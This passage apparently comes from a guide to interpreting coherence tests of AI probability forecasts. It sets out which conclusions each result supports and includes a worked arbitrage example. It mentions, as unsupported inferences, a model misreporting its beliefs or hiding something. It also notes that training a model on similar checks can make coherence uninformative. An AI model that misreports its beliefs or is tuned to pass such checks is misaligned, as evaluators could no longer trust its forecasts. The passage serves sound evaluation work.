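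### What an evaluator can report

The table lists what an evaluator can conclude from each kind of result before the outcomes are known.

| Result | Supported conclusion | Unsupported conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The answers contradict each other | At least one answer is wrong, by at least the arbitrage profit | The model misreported its beliefs |
| The answers are coherent | They could come from one distribution | The forecast is accurate, calibrated or honest |
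| Violations are more common on one topic than on a similar one | Something about the topic affects the answers | The model is hiding something about the topic |
| Choices don't fit the stated probabilities | The stated numbers don't fully explain the choices | The choices reveal the model's true belief |

The report should say whether the developer repaired the answers or trained the model on similar checks, since either could make coherence less informative. It should also give results separately for questions that resolve sooner, with their dates, so readers can see how far the evidence of accuracy extends.

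The original solar ladder had an arbitrage profit of 0.063, so an evaluator could write: "At least one of these eight probabilities is wrong by 6.3 percentage points or more. We don't know which one or why. The test does not show whether the model stated what it believes." If the answers had been coherent, the evaluator would replace the first two sentences with "We found no contradictions among these eight probabilities" and keep the last.
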